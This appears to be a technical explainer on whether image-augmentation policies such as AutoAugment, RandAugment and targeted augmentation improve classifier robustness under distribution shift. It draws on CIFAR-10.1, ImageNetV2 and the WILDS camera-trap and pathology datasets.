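This predicts 64.2% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for a network with 76% clean accuracy, and 66.4% for one with 78%. A policy that raises a network's clean accuracy from 76% to 78% and its ImageNetV2 accuracy from 64.2% to 66.4% therefore adds 2.2 points under shift but no effective robustness.

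A policy with high effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because it can lower both accuracies and still leave the network above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), which is the change in shifted accuracy when network f becomes f′. On one test with video frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50s had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they classified those frames less accurately than an ordinary ResNet-50.

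### AutoAugment on CIFAR-10.1

Cubuk and colleagues made the earliest comparison in 2018 by testing their best CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-10.1. The table compares this network with two that Recht and colleagues had already tested.

| Network | Error, original set (%) | Error, CIFAR-10.1 (%) | Increase (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 3.1 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 2.9 | 7.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
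| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop and AutoAugment | 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Cubuk and colleagues describe this as a "significantly smaller drop in accuracy". AutoAugment's drop was smaller in percentage points, but its error grew by a larger factor, nearly tripling while the other two errors grew about two and a half times. Neither measure adjusts for the higher clean accuracy of AutoAugment's network.

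A fitted line does take it into account. In their 2018 paper, Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.62 between original and new accuracy, so each extra point on CIFAR-10 came with about 1.6 extra points on CIFAR-10.1. They fitted this line before any AutoAugment network was available, which makes it a clean baseline. For the two PyramidNets, it gives:

- gain on the original set: 98.5 − 96.9 = 1.6 points
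- predicted gain on CIFAR-10.1: 1.62 × 1.6 ≈ 2.6 points
- actual gain on CIFAR-10.1: 95.6 − 92.3 = 3.3 points

The drop between the two test sets shrank by 1.7 points, from 4.6 to 2.9. Higher clean accuracy predicts a reduction of 2.6 − 1.6 = 1.0 points, about 60% of the actual reduction. The prediction rises to 1.1 points with the slope of 1.69 that Recht and colleagues found in 2019 after adding five AutoAugment networks. The drop is 1.2 points smaller than with Shake-Shake, and clean accuracy predicts 0.9 points of that difference.

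AutoAugment raised PyramidNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by 3.3 points, which is 0.7 points more than its gain on the clean test set predicts. Those 0.7 points are about 14 of the 2,000 images. Sampling alone gives the 3.3-point gain a 95% margin of at least 0.8 points, and the margin is that small only if the AutoAugment network made no mistakes that the other network avoided. AutoAugment clearly raised accuracy on the new images, but these two networks don't show that it did so by more than the clean gain predicts.

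Cutout could also explain some of the excess. AutoAugment's training included it, but the training of the ShakeDrop network that Recht and colleagues tested apparently did not. They report that adding Cutout to a Shake-Shake network raised clean accuracy by only 0.12 points but accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 by about 1.5. For a Wide-ResNet-28-10, the gains were about 1 and 2.2 points. Cutout raised error on CIFAR-10-C, so a method that improves accuracy on new photographs can still reduce it on corrupted ones.

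### Why the points fall on a line

The straight line is also flawed near the top of the scale, because it predicts that a network with 100% clean accuracy would still misclassify 3.5% of CIFAR-10.1. AutoAugment's networks are the closest to 100%.

Recht and colleagues got a better fit by first transforming accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale at high accuracies, where the remaining errors are harder to remove. Taori and colleagues use a similar scale, the logit, for their β.

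A simple model shows how such a line could arise. Give every image a difficulty τ and every network a skill s, and let the network classify the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the network's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

For an original set with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and a new set with μ₂ and σ₂², it follows that

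Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = u · Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) + v

with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

If u = 1 and v = −0.4, the new set is somewhat harder but equally varied. A network with 97% clean accuracy gets 93.1% on the new set, and one with 98.5% gets 96.2%. The 1.5-point gain in clean accuracy becomes a 3.1-point gain under shift, although the networks differ only in skill. Recht and colleagues warn against taking this model as the true explanation, but it shows that the drop in accuracy can shrink without any special robustness.

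Recht and colleagues list enough accuracies to repeat the AutoAugment test on this scale. A least-squares line through the 29 CIFAR-10 networks that did not use AutoAugment has u ≈ 0.96 and v ≈ −0.41. They don't report this fit. The table compares it with the straight line from 2018, with all figures in percent.

| AutoAugment network | Original accuracy | CIFAR-10.1 accuracy | Straight line predicts | Φ⁻¹ line predicts |
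|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 98.4 | 95.5 | 93.9 | 95.0 |
| Shake-Shake, width 112 | 98.1 | 93.9 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| Shake-Shake, width 96 | 98.0 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 94.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.9 |
| Shake-Shake, width 32 | 97.3 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 92.5 |

All five networks are above the straight line, by 0.8 points on average. Three are slightly above the Φ⁻¹ line and two slightly below it, with an average excess of less than 0.1 points. AutoAugment's apparent robustness on CIFAR-10.1 therefore disappears when the baseline is the Φ⁻¹ line, which fits better. Both lines are extrapolated here, because no network without AutoAugment exceeded 97.1% clean accuracy.

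Augmentation may add so little beyond its gain in clean accuracy because the new images don't seem to differ from the originals in any consistent visual way that an operation could imitate. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell original CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, when guessing gives 50%. The networks would probably have done better if the new images had been consistently darker, more tilted or differently coloured.

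On ImageNet, the shift depends strongly on which correctly labeled photographs end up in the test set. Recht and colleagues measured how often paid workers selected each photograph as an example of its class, and built three test sets from the same pool:

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
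| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Most frequently selected photographs | 0.93 | +2.1 |

ImageNetV2 usually refers to the matched version. Accuracy varied by 14 points between the sets, although their photographs all came from Flickr and were correctly labelled. Recht and colleagues could not say why the less frequently selected photographs are harder, but they suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses as possible reasons. Operations like rotation and recolouring might help with a filter, but they can't show a network the back of a dog it has only seen from the front.

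### AutoAugment and RandAugment among 204 networks

Taori and colleagues tested the same question much more broadly, with 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. Seven of the conditions are natural shifts, which come from five collections:

| Collection | New images | Fit of the line (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Flickr photographs selected like ImageNet's | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | objects in a variety of scenes, 113 shared classes | 0.95 |
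| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 1,109 video frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | 2,530 frames from YouTube videos | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | bent at ResNet-50's accuracy |

Each of the two video collections provides two tests. One measures accuracy on single frames, and the other counts a frame as correct only if the network also classifies the similar frames around it correctly.

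Eight of the 204 networks are EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment alone, and two are EfficientNets trained with RandAugment alone. Nine more EfficientNets combined AutoAugment with adversarial images, and one combined RandAugment with extra training data. None used TrivialAugment, which appeared a year later. Taori and colleagues count the ten that used only a policy as "standard" networks rather than robustness methods, so these ten helped determine the baseline. They are also among the most accurate of the 78 standard networks, so they move the upper end of the fitted line closer to their own results, which brings their scores closer to zero.

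Comparing EfficientNets with and without a policy largely avoids this problem, because the same baseline applies to both. The table uses the figures that Taori and colleagues list for ImageNetV2.

| Network | Clean accuracy, no policy (%) | Clean accuracy, AutoAugment (%) | ρ, no policy | ρ, AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 77.91 | 78.72 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 78.89 | 79.78 | −0.39 | 0.17 |
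| EfficientNet-B3 | 80.21 | 81.05 | −0.48 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 82.23 | 82.55 | −0.64 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.11 | 83.63 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Effective robustness was higher with AutoAugment in all five pairs, by 0.45 points on average. This is slightly more favorable to AutoAugment than the general conclusion of Taori and colleagues, who found little or no benefit from the robustness methods they tested. But the effect is very small. Three ordinary ResNet-50s in the same list range from −0.77 to −0.36, so a difference of 0.4 can arise without a policy. The five pairs also share one set of 10,000 photographs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across five separate experiments would be. Even if the whole 0.45 points is real, a network with 80% clean accuracy still loses more than 11 points on ImageNetV2.

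RandAugment did about as well as AutoAugment. On EfficientNet-B5, effective robustness was 0.08 with RandAugment and 0.25 with AutoAugment. On EfficientNet-B7, it was 0.11 with RandAugment and 0.32 with AutoAugment. These differences correspond to about 20 photographs, which is too few to show that AutoAugment's searched policy is better.

For the other collections, Taori and colleagues show individual networks only as points on plots. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the standard networks as a group are close to the line, so the ten that used a policy are unlikely to be far above it.

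Raw gains on ImageNet-A can be misleading. Networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 score barely above chance on it, because it contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Above that level, each extra point of clean accuracy comes with at least eight extra points on ImageNet-A. A policy that raises clean accuracy by half a point should therefore add four points or more, which could easily be mistaken for a large gain in robustness. Taori and colleagues found that robustness methods for the ResNet-50 had little effect on ImageNet-A.

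### Corruption gains seldom carry over

Policies that help on corrupted images may not help on new photographs. For networks outside the standard group, Taori and colleagues correlated accuracy on corrupted images with effective robustness on each natural shift. The correlation was 0.24 on ImageNetV2 and −0.01 on ObjectNet, but 0.61 on single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 on single frames from YTBB-Robust.

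Individual networks show the same gap. AugMix raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 50.8%, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose only from −0.77 to −0.53. EfficientNet-B7 reached 69.1% on corrupted images with RandAugment and 62.8% with AutoAugment, but its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was slightly lower with RandAugment.

The higher correlations on video frames make sense if those frames contain some of the same distortions. Online video is compressed, and moving objects blur. On YTBB-Robust, several ResNet-50s trained on a corruption from ImageNet-C, or on greyscale images, did have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness:

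| Training distortion | Clean accuracy (%) | ρ, ImageNetV2 | ρ, YTBB-Robust | τ, YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 63.3 | 0.49 | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Pixelation | 68.5 | 1.17 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| JPEG compression | 73.6 | −0.21 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG | 72.7 | 0.05 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 0.21 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

All five networks had lower clean accuracy than an ordinary ResNet-50, which has 76.1%, but did better on these frames. JPEG compression brought the largest actual gain, which fits the idea that training helped where it resembled the shift. The greyscale result is harder to explain this way.

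The pattern did not hold across the other natural shifts. YTBB-Robust is also the least reliable of these tests, because its classes match ImageNet's poorly, it has few images, and its baseline fits worst. Taori and colleagues compared dozens of ResNet-50 variants, some of which would score well on one small test by chance. None of the five used a policy like AutoAugment, so the table is better evidence for matching a distortion to a known shift than for using broad random policies.

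### Paintings and sculptures

ImageNet-R provides the clearest example of augmentation helping on images that were not made by editing test photographs. It contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Dan Hendrycks and others introduced it in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), along with DeepAugment, which alters a training image by passing it through an image-to-image network whose weights and activations have been distorted.

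In tests by Taori and colleagues, DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger ResNeXt-101. The ResNet-50's effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.08, so the benefit depended on the kind of shift. The renditions in ImageNet-R change texture and colour but mostly keep shape, and DeepAugment's distortions probably do something similar.

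Accuracy on corrupted images was also more informative for ImageNet-R. Among robustness methods other than adversarial training, it had a correlation of 0.76 with effective robustness on that dataset. A network that relies less on fine texture should do better on both noisy photographs and drawings, which would explain the correlation.

An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a method that adds adversarial images to training, had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of the models trained without extra data, at 57.8%. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points. All the AdvProp networks that Taori and colleagues tested also used AutoAugment, but AutoAugment probably contributed little, because adversarially trained networks without it also did well, including one with an effective robustness of 22.7 points.

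### Why more training data helped

Training on much more data was the only approach that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts. Even so, the gains on ImageNetV2 were small and uneven:

| Network | Training data | ρ, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 | a billion Instagram images | up to 1.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2, Noisy Student | ImageNet and 300 million Google images | 1.1 |
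| ResNet-101 | the same 300 million Google images | −0.2 |
| Five BiT networks | the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 classes | −1.4 to −0.3 |

The accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank the most with the Noisy Student network, from 8.6 points to 7.5. That network also trained with RandAugment, so extra data may not be the only cause of the improvement.

Effective robustness doesn't seem to depend on the number of training images. Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as one thirty-second of ImageNet, and on 125, 250 or 500 of its classes. Accuracy changed a lot, but effective robustness didn't. Adding similar images improved a network's accuracy on both test sets and moved it along the line. To move above the line, a network probably has to train on kinds of images that the original training set lacked. A billion Instagram pictures can include unusual poses, odd lighting and drawings,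 but also images very much like those in the test set. Taori and colleagues raise this possibility for ImageNet-R, where networks with extra data reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points, though nobody had counted the renditions in the Instagram set.

Augmentation also makes the training images more varied, but only in ways that someone has programmed. For example, shearing and posterizing a photo of a horse doesn't change which horse it shows, its pose or the fence behind it.

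### Shifts of a chosen size

Real test sets don't come with a measure of how far they are from the training data. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, made shifts of known size by using an image generator for both training and test images. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture resembling those in CIFAR-10, or in ten ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. Training images come from one region of the possible lists, S_train, and test images from another, S_shift. They define the intensity of a shift by how much of the test region lies outside the training region:

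intensity = 1 − |S_train ∩ S_shift| / |S_shift|

If three quarters of the test region overlaps with the training region, the intensity is 0.25. The test images look ordinary to people at every intensity, but accuracy falls steadily as intensity rises.

Friedman and Chowers trained several network types with and without RandAugment at its default settings. In the example they show in detail, RandAugment raised every network's clean accuracy, and accuracy fell more slowly as the test images moved away from the training images. A drop of about 10% remained. They suggest that augmentation widens the training region, which makes the shift effectively smaller.

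This is better evidence for RandAugment than the ImageNetV2 figures, since the comparison is controlled and the direction was the same for every network. Higher clean accuracy could still explain some of the slower decline, as it did on CIFAR-10.1. Friedman and Chowers plot the rate of decline against clean accuracy, but they don't calculate the rate that the higher clean accuracy predicts. A generator's images may also differ from one another in simpler ways than real photographs do, which would make it easier for programmed edits to cover those differences.

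Their experiments also support distinguishing the number of training images from their variety. Doubling the training set within the same region did not make a ResNet-20 more robust, but training it on images from all regions eliminated the accuracy drop.

### Transformers and pretrained networks

The networks that Taori and colleagues tested date from 2020 or earlier, and almost all are convolutional. Many networks now are vision transformers, or are pretrained on web-scale datasets and then briefly fine-tuned on the target task. The older results don't establish whether a searched or random policy adds effective robustness to these newer networks.

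Friedman and Chowers found that a vision transformer trained from scratch was less robust than a ResNet-20. Their training sets were only as large as CIFAR-10's, and transformers usually need far more data, so this result is weak evidence about large pretrained transformers.

Pretraining could reduce what a policy adds, because a network trained on millions of varied photographs has less to gain from edited copies of a few thousand. It could also make a policy more useful, if the edits keep the network from overfitting to the smaller dataset during fine-tuning. Testing which happens would require fine-tuning the same pretrained network with and without the policy, and comparing both with a baseline fitted to other fine-tuned networks. If the baseline were fitted to networks trained only on ImageNet, robustness from pretraining would appear to come from the policy.

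## Accuracy on data from new cameras and hospitals

RandAugment raises accuracy on photographs from unfamiliar cameras and on tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. Targeted augmentation, which varies a feature known to differ between the training data and the new data, raises accuracy much more.

### RandAugment and targeted augmentation on WILDS

Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on iWildCam and Camelyon17, the WILDS datasets of animal photographs and lymph-node tissue. The training sets cover 243 cameras and three hospitals, each of which they call a domain. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for iWildCam and trained a DenseNet-121 from scratch for Camelyon17. They allowed up to ten tuning runs per method, and for RandAugment the tuning included whether to apply one or two operations per image. The final scores average five runs on iWildCam and 20 on Camelyon17.

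Their targeted augmentation for iWildCam is copy-paste, which moves an animal to another background:

1. A mask, which other software has already produced, separates the animal from its surroundings.
2. The program looks for training photographs without an animal. There are 48,021 of these among 129,809.
3. It keeps only those from cameras that have also photographed the same species, and picks one at random.
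4. It pastes the animal onto that photograph and keeps the label.

The augmentation can therefore move an elephant from one savanna to another, but not to a forest in Guatemala. For Camelyon17, Gao and colleagues used stain colour jitter, which slightly changes how much dye the tissue appears to have absorbed.

The table gives macro F1 for iWildCam and accuracy for Camelyon17, both in percent. The figures in brackets are the difference from training without augmentation. Camelyon17 has no in-distribution test set, so its in-distribution figures come from validation images.

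| Dataset and augmentation | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, none | 46.5 | 30.2 |
| iWildCam, RandAugment | 48.9 (+2.4) | 33.3 (+3.1) |
| iWildCam, Cutout | 47.9 (+1.4) | 32.6 (+2.4) |
| iWildCam, CutMix | 45.2 (−1.3) | 28.4 (−1.8) |
| iWildCam, copy-paste | 50.2 (+3.7) | 36.5 (+6.3) |
| Camelyon17, none | 89.3 | 65.2 |
| Camelyon17, RandAugment | 94.9 (+5.6) | 75.3 (+10.1) |
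| Camelyon17, CutMix | 84.7 (−4.6) | 60.9 (−4.3) |
| Camelyon17, stain colour jitter | 96.7 (+7.4) | 90.5 (+25.3) |

On iWildCam, RandAugment helped only slightly more on new cameras than on familiar ones. Gao and colleagues compared the results with a line that earlier researchers had fitted to many networks, relating scores on familiar cameras to scores on new ones. RandAugment and the other general-purpose augmentations moved networks along this line, so they added no effective robustness, while copy-paste moved the network above it. The gap between familiar and new cameras shrank only from 16.3 points without augmentation to 15.6 with RandAugment and 13.7 with copy-paste. The augmented networks also trained on mirrored images, which may account for a little of each gain.

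On Camelyon17, RandAugment raised accuracy nearly twice as much at the new hospital as at the familiar ones. But the error rate at the new hospital was also much higher to begin with, and RandAugment removed a smaller share of the errors there (29%, compared with 52% at the familiar hospitals). Stain colour jitter removed 73% of the errors at the new hospital and 69% at the familiar ones.

Results on Camelyon17 also vary a lot between training runs. Without augmentation, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of 2.6 points, which implies that single runs typically differ from the average by about 12 points. With RandAugment, they typically differ by about 8 points. The average gain of 10.1 points is more than three standard errors, so it is credible for this test set. But if scores are normally distributed, a single network trained without RandAugment would score higher than one trained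 with it about a quarter of the time. The test set represents only one new hospital.

### Four kinds of feature

To explain these results, Gao and colleagues classify image features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help predict the label across domains in general.

| | Similar in all domains | Varies between domains |
|---|---|---|
| Helps to predict the label | the animal itself | habitat; tumour features related to cancer stage |
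| Doesn't help | which way the animal faces | number of trees in the background; stain colour |

Habitat varies from camera to camera, but it helps identify animals at all of them. Wild elephants, for example, live in savannas and not in Guatemala. Habitat matters most when the animal is blurred, distant or half hidden. Cancer stage varies between hospitals because their patients differ. In two of the three training hospitals, most patients had an earlier stage, while nearly half of those in the third had a later one. Stage affects how the tumour looks, so a network should keep using features related to stage.

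Stain colour correlates with the tumour label in the training hospitals, so a network can classify many training images correctly with a colour threshold. The threshold is unreliable at a hospital with a different stain, because stain colour doesn't help predict tumours across hospitals in general.

Generic augmentation varies features that are unrelated to both the domain and the label, such as the direction an animal faces. Domain-invariant augmentation varies all features that differ between domains, including those that help predict the label, such as habitat. Targeted augmentation varies only the features that differ between domains and don't help predict the label.

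To test whether preserving habitat matters, Gao and colleagues let copy-paste use backgrounds from every training camera, instead of only those that had seen the same species. Out-of-distribution macro F1 fell from 36.5% to 34.7%. When they allowed only backgrounds from the same country, it was 36.7%, indistinguishable from the original 36.5%. Choosing cameras that had seen the same species therefore seems to be a good substitute for knowing the habitat.

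Choosing an augmentation by its in-distribution accuracy can lead to worse accuracy on new cameras. Copy-paste with backgrounds from every camera scored 47.1% in-distribution, below RandAugment's 48.9%, but beat RandAugment by 1.4 points on new cameras.

The mismatch was larger on BirdCalls, a dataset that Gao and colleagues assembled from bird recordings. They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, and trained an image classifier on the spectrograms. The task is to recognize species in recordings from microphones that were not used for the training data. The figures are macro F1 in percent.

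| Augmentation | Familiar microphones | New microphones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| SpecAugment | 71.4 | 22.8 |
| Colour jitter | 73.8 | 26.1 |
| Calls pasted onto recordings from any region | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Calls pasted onto recordings from the same region | 75.6 | 37.8 |

SpecAugment, which blanks out strips of the spectrogram much as Cutout blanks out squares, improved results slightly on familiar microphones but lowered them by five points on new ones. The two pasting methods, both of which also jitter the spectrogram's colours, scored nearly the same on familiar microphones but differed by four points on new ones. Keeping background sounds such as insect calls helps a network because they reveal the region, and most of the bird species live in only one of the three regions.

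### A linear model of new domains

Gao and colleagues then analysed a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each domain has hidden attributes, some useful and some spurious, which vary between domains with variance τ². Every example shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ². The label is

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise

where x_obj is the object itself, μ_robust is the domain's useful attributes, such as its habitat, and the two β terms are fixed weights. Spurious attributes don't appear in the formula. Training can nevertheless teach a predictor to use them:

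1. The predictor can't observe the habitat directly, only noisy signs of it.
2. Each training camera has one habitat and one set of spurious details, such as a particular fallen tree.
3. With few cameras, the fallen tree is enough to identify the camera, and so its habitat.
4. The predictor gives the fallen tree some weight, which improves its estimates at familiar cameras.
5. At a new camera, a fallen tree has no connection with the habitat, so the same weight adds error.

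More photographs from the same cameras don't solve this problem, because they repeat the same combinations of habitat and detail. Only more cameras or artificial changes from augmentation can break up those combinations.

The results compare each predictor's error in new domains with the lowest error that any linear predictor could achieve. They assume unlimited examples from each training domain. Let D be the number of training domains, p the number of domain-dependent features, q the number of those that are useful, and γ² = τ²/σ². The excess error of a predictor that ignores every domain-dependent feature is

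C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

and the excess errors for the different kinds of augmentation are:

| Augmentation | Average excess error in new domains |
|---|---|
| None or generic | at least C(1 − D/p), if D is below p |
| Domain-invariant | exactly C |
| Targeted | at most C[ 1/D + 2(q + 2) log(4Dq) / (D(1 + γ²r)²) ] |

In the last row, r can be any number between 0 and 1 for which D exceeds 2(q + 2) log(4Dq)/(1 − r)². The limit for targeted augmentation depends on q, the number of useful features, rather than the much larger p.

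In their simulations, Gao and colleagues set q to 5, p to 505 and γ² to 10. With these values and 243 training domains, the number of cameras in iWildCam, the excess error would be at least 52% of C (1 − 243/505) with no augmentation or generic augmentation. It would be at most 3.5% of C with targeted augmentation and r = 0.3.

In this model, generic augmentation has no effect when examples are unlimited, yet RandAugment clearly helped on real images. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to limited data. In simulations, generic augmentation reduced error in new domains with 5,000 examples but not with 100,000, because with fewer examples it kept the predictor from memorizing individual ones. RandAugment may have helped on iWildCam and Camelyon17 for the same reason.

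RandAugment is also not purely generic, because it changes brightness and saturation, and light and colour differ between cameras. Some of its operations therefore probably vary the right features by accident. This would make it a weak form of targeted augmentation, mixed with operations unrelated to the shift. The linear model can't show how much of RandAugment's gain comes from this and how much from reduced memorization.

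The mathematical guarantee for targeted augmentation also doesn't apply to Camelyon17, where the method had its greatest success. The guarantee requires at least 29 training domains even with a single useful feature, and Camelyon17 has three training hospitals. The mathematical model is better evidence for why spurious features cause errors than for how much removing them should help.

Results for domain-invariant methods only partly fit the theory. LISA, which blends images of the same class from different domains, scored 29.6% on new iWildCam cameras, slightly worse than no augmentation. On Camelyon17 it reached 73.6%, 8.4 points better than no augmentation and almost as good as RandAugment. The simulations with 5,000 examples showed a benefit from domain-invariant augmentation when there were few domains, so the Camelyon17 result doesn't necessarily contradict the theory.

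### Nineteen methods on six datasets

Gao and colleagues tuned RandAugment for each dataset. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tested it with one fixed setting, much as most people use it. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Two were iWildCam and Camelyon17, and the other four contained simple objects, such as coloured shapes or toys, that varied in known ways.

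They created three kinds of shift by controlling which images the training set contained:

- Under spurious correlation, two attributes go together in training but not in testing. For Camelyon17, nearly all the training patches with one label came from three hospitals, and nearly all those with the other label came from the remaining two.
- Under low-data drift, some values of an attribute are rare in training but common in testing, such as patches from certain hospitals.
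- Under unseen data shift, some values are completely absent from training. This is the usual WILDS test, with new hospitals or cameras.

RandAugment and AutoAugment gave less consistent results across datasets than standard ImageNet augmentation (here, random crops and colour jitter). ImageNet augmentation generally improved accuracy under all three shifts. Under unseen data shift, ImageNet augmentation and ImageNet pretraining ranked high most consistently among the 19 methods, but no method was best everywhere. Pretraining helped most on the four simpler datasets but not on Camelyon17, where augmentation and the domain-invariance method DANN did best.

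Part of the inconsistency may come from using policies made for other images. Wiles and colleagues set RandAugment to N = 3 and M = 5 on every dataset, the values its developers had chosen for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. For AutoAugment, they used the ImageNet policy on iWildCam and the published CIFAR-10 policy on every other dataset. They therefore augmented tissue slides with a policy found on photos of animals and vehicles. These are fair tests of ready-made policies, but a tuned policy might have been more reliable.

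Wiles and colleagues offer another explanation, close to Gao and colleagues' idea of targeting. They argue that augmentation helps when it imitates an attribute that varies, and that otherwise the network may waste capacity learning to ignore irrelevant changes. To test this, they trained networks with one RandAugment operation at a time, leaving some randomly chosen images unaltered. The Invert operation helped on two of the simpler datasets but hurt on two others and on iWildCam.

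dSprites is one of the datasets on which Invert improved accuracy. The task was to name a shape in a colour absent from training. Inverting an image's colours supplies colours that the training set lacks, which would explain the gain. When Wiles and colleagues reversed the task and had networks name the colour of an unfamiliar shape, all 19 methods were almost perfectly accurate, so augmentation had little to improve. Whether an operation helps therefore depends on the label as well as the images.

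On iWildCam, the best results came from a vision transformer and a small network without convolutions. This is surprising, and the choice of score may matter. Wiles and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy and Gao and colleagues used macro F1, so their iWildCam results can't be compared directly. About 37% of iWildCam's training photographs contain no animal, so a network can get a respectable accuracy by recognizing empty scenes and a few common species, but macro F1 would penalize it for missing the rare ones.

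### Small training sets

Wiles and colleagues also reduced the size of the training set. RandAugment, AutoAugment and the other hand-designed augmentations then did poorly, while pretraining and learned augmentation held up well. Learned augmentation uses a generative network to give an image a different attribute, such as another hospital's appearance.

This seems to conflict with AutoAugment's results, since its largest gains came with only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images or 1,000 SVHN images. But those gains were measured on test images from the same distribution as the training images, and the policies came from a search on the same small sets. In Wiles and colleagues' experiments, the policies came from elsewhere, and some attribute values made up only 0.1% of the training images. RandAugment can make more versions of common cases, but it can't supply a missing camera angle or another hospital's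 stain unless one of its operations happens to imitate it.

Strong distortion may also be harmful when the training set is small. The RandAugment paper suggested this after finding that small CIFAR-10 training sets did best with weaker distortions. Gao and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle whether strong distortion is harmful in such cases, because its generic augmentation replaced only features unrelated to the label, while real operations can also damage the object. Having only a small dataset from a few hospitals is therefore a poor reason to expect a ready-made policy to help much.

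### Two operations called colour jitter

Wiles and colleagues report that colour jitter harms performance on Camelyon17. Stain colour jitter, which changes images differently despite its similar name, gave Gao and colleagues their best result on the same dataset, a gain of 25.3 points.

In the experiments with single RandAugment operations, the harmful one was Color, which changes saturation. For each pixel, it calculates a grey of the same brightness and moves the pixel towards or away from that grey:

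new value = grey + f · (old value − grey)

If f is 0 the picture becomes black and white, and if f is 1 nothing changes.

Stain colour jitter instead works with amounts of dye. Dye absorbs light, and each additional layer absorbs the same share of what remains, so the amount of dye is proportional to the logarithm of the light that gets through. Let x be a pixel's red, green and blue values as shares of full brightness, and let M be a fixed table of how strongly each dye absorbs each colour. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, the calculation is

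S = −log(x) · M⁻¹

new x = exp( −(αS + β) · M )

S is the estimated amount of each dye. The program draws α between 1 − σ and 1 + σ, and β between −σ and σ. Gao and colleagues tried values of σ between 0.05 and 0.1, so α changes the amount of dye by at most 10%.

The table shows what each operation does to one purple pixel. For stain colour jitter, α is 1.1 for every dye and β is 0.

| Operation | Red, green, blue | Brightness |
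|---|---|---|
| None | 150, 100, 180 | 124 |
| Color, f = 0.5 | 137, 112, 152 | 124 |
| Color, f = 1.5 | 163, 88, 208 | 124 |
| Stain colour jitter | 142, 91, 174 | 116 |

Color makes the purple duller or more vivid but leaves its brightness unchanged. Stain colour jitter darkens all three values, as a little more dye would. If β isn't 0, it also changes the proportions of the dyes, which moves the tissue between purple and pink. Laboratories' slides differ in the amounts and proportions of dye, a shift that stain colour jitter imitates and Color mostly doesn't. At low settings, Color also fades the contrast between purple and pink tissue, and that contrast may help a network recognize a tumour.

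The harm from Color may also be smaller than it sounds. Wiles and colleagues plotted each operation's deviation from a mean, so it is unclear whether Color did worse than no augmentation or only worse than the other operations. The standard ImageNet augmentation that did well in their ranking included colour jitter, though that ranking combined all six datasets. Their results are therefore not evidence that changing the colours of tissue slides is always harmful.

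*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021), by Alexander Robey and others, provides a useful way to sort RandAugment's operations. For an experiment on Camelyon17, it used the same saturation operation as its "color jitter", and also split RandAugment into two versions:

| Version | Operations |
|---|---|
| Geometric only | Rotate, ShearY, TranslateX, TranslateY, Cutout |
| Colour only | AutoContrast, Equalize, Invert, Posterize, Solarize, SolarizeAdd, Color, Contrast, Brightness, Sharpness |

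The geometric version of RandAugment is close to generic augmentation because it leaves the stain unchanged, so a network can still rely on the stain. TranslateX, TranslateY and Cutout can also hide the central square that the label describes, which can make the label wrong.

The colour version changes how the stain looks, but few of its ten operations do so realistically. Brightness and Contrast come closest, because a slide with more dye is darker. Invert and Solarize produce colours that no laboratory would get from these dyes. Gao and colleagues tested only the full RandAugment list, which includes both kinds of operation, so their 10-point gain can't be attributed to either kind.

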